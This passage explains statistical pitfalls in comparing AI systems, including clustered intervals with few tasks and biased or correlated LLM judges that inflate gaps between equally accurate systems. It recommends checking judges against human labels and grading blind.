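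Treating all ten tasks as one cluster doesn't help. Deviations from the mean add up to zero, so the CR0 estimate with a single cluster is always zero. Adding tasks only narrows the interval around the wrong value. The evaluator has to find such an error in other ways, such as reading the logs of failed runs or repeating some of those runs with a longer time limit.

Language models that grade answers, known as judges, can cause the same problem. Let $s$ be the probability that a judge accepts a correct answer and $f$ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A system with a true pass rate of $\theta$ then has an expected measured rate of:

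$$f + (s-f)\,\theta$$

If $s$ and $f$ are the same for both systems, the judge multiplies the true gap by $s-f$, which shrinks it but cannot create a gap where none exists. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a way to correct the bias in measured rates, with intervals that account for the judge's errors. The correction requires a set of answers with reliable human labels.

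A more serious error arises when the judge favours one system. Suppose both systems are right on 60% of tasks and the judge accepts 95% of correct answers from either. If it accepts 30% of A's wrong answers, because A writes longer ones, but only 10% of B's, the measured pass rates are 69% and 61%. With thousands of tasks, this 8-point gap would be highly statistically significant even though the systems are equally accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies such differences between models as the key risk of using one shared set of labels to correct every model's score.

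A better judge reduces the bias but may not remove it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) padded answers with harmless text and found that a measure of bias towards length was 0.547 for a small judge and about 0.13 for a much stronger one. Asking the same judge repeatedly helps little. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same answer carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings on a benchmark for checking answers. Judges from different companies can also share errors. The 2026 paper found that mixing model families did not make the judges' errors independent when they all had the same prompt.

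Close agreement with human graders doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. In Arawjo's simulations, tests on uncorrected judge scores often found differences between equally good systems, and for ratings the risk of this error could be greatest when agreement was high. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends checking a judge against human labels and reporting its rates of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting answers, with confidence intervals clustered by question. Comparing these error rates between systems A and B would show whether the judge favours one of them.

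Arawjo's software corrects for judge errors only when there are at least 50 judge-scored items, so it can't help with ten tasks. But ten tasks and two systems produce only twenty answers, which people can often grade themselves. They should grade without knowing which system wrote each answer, because human graders can have favourites too.
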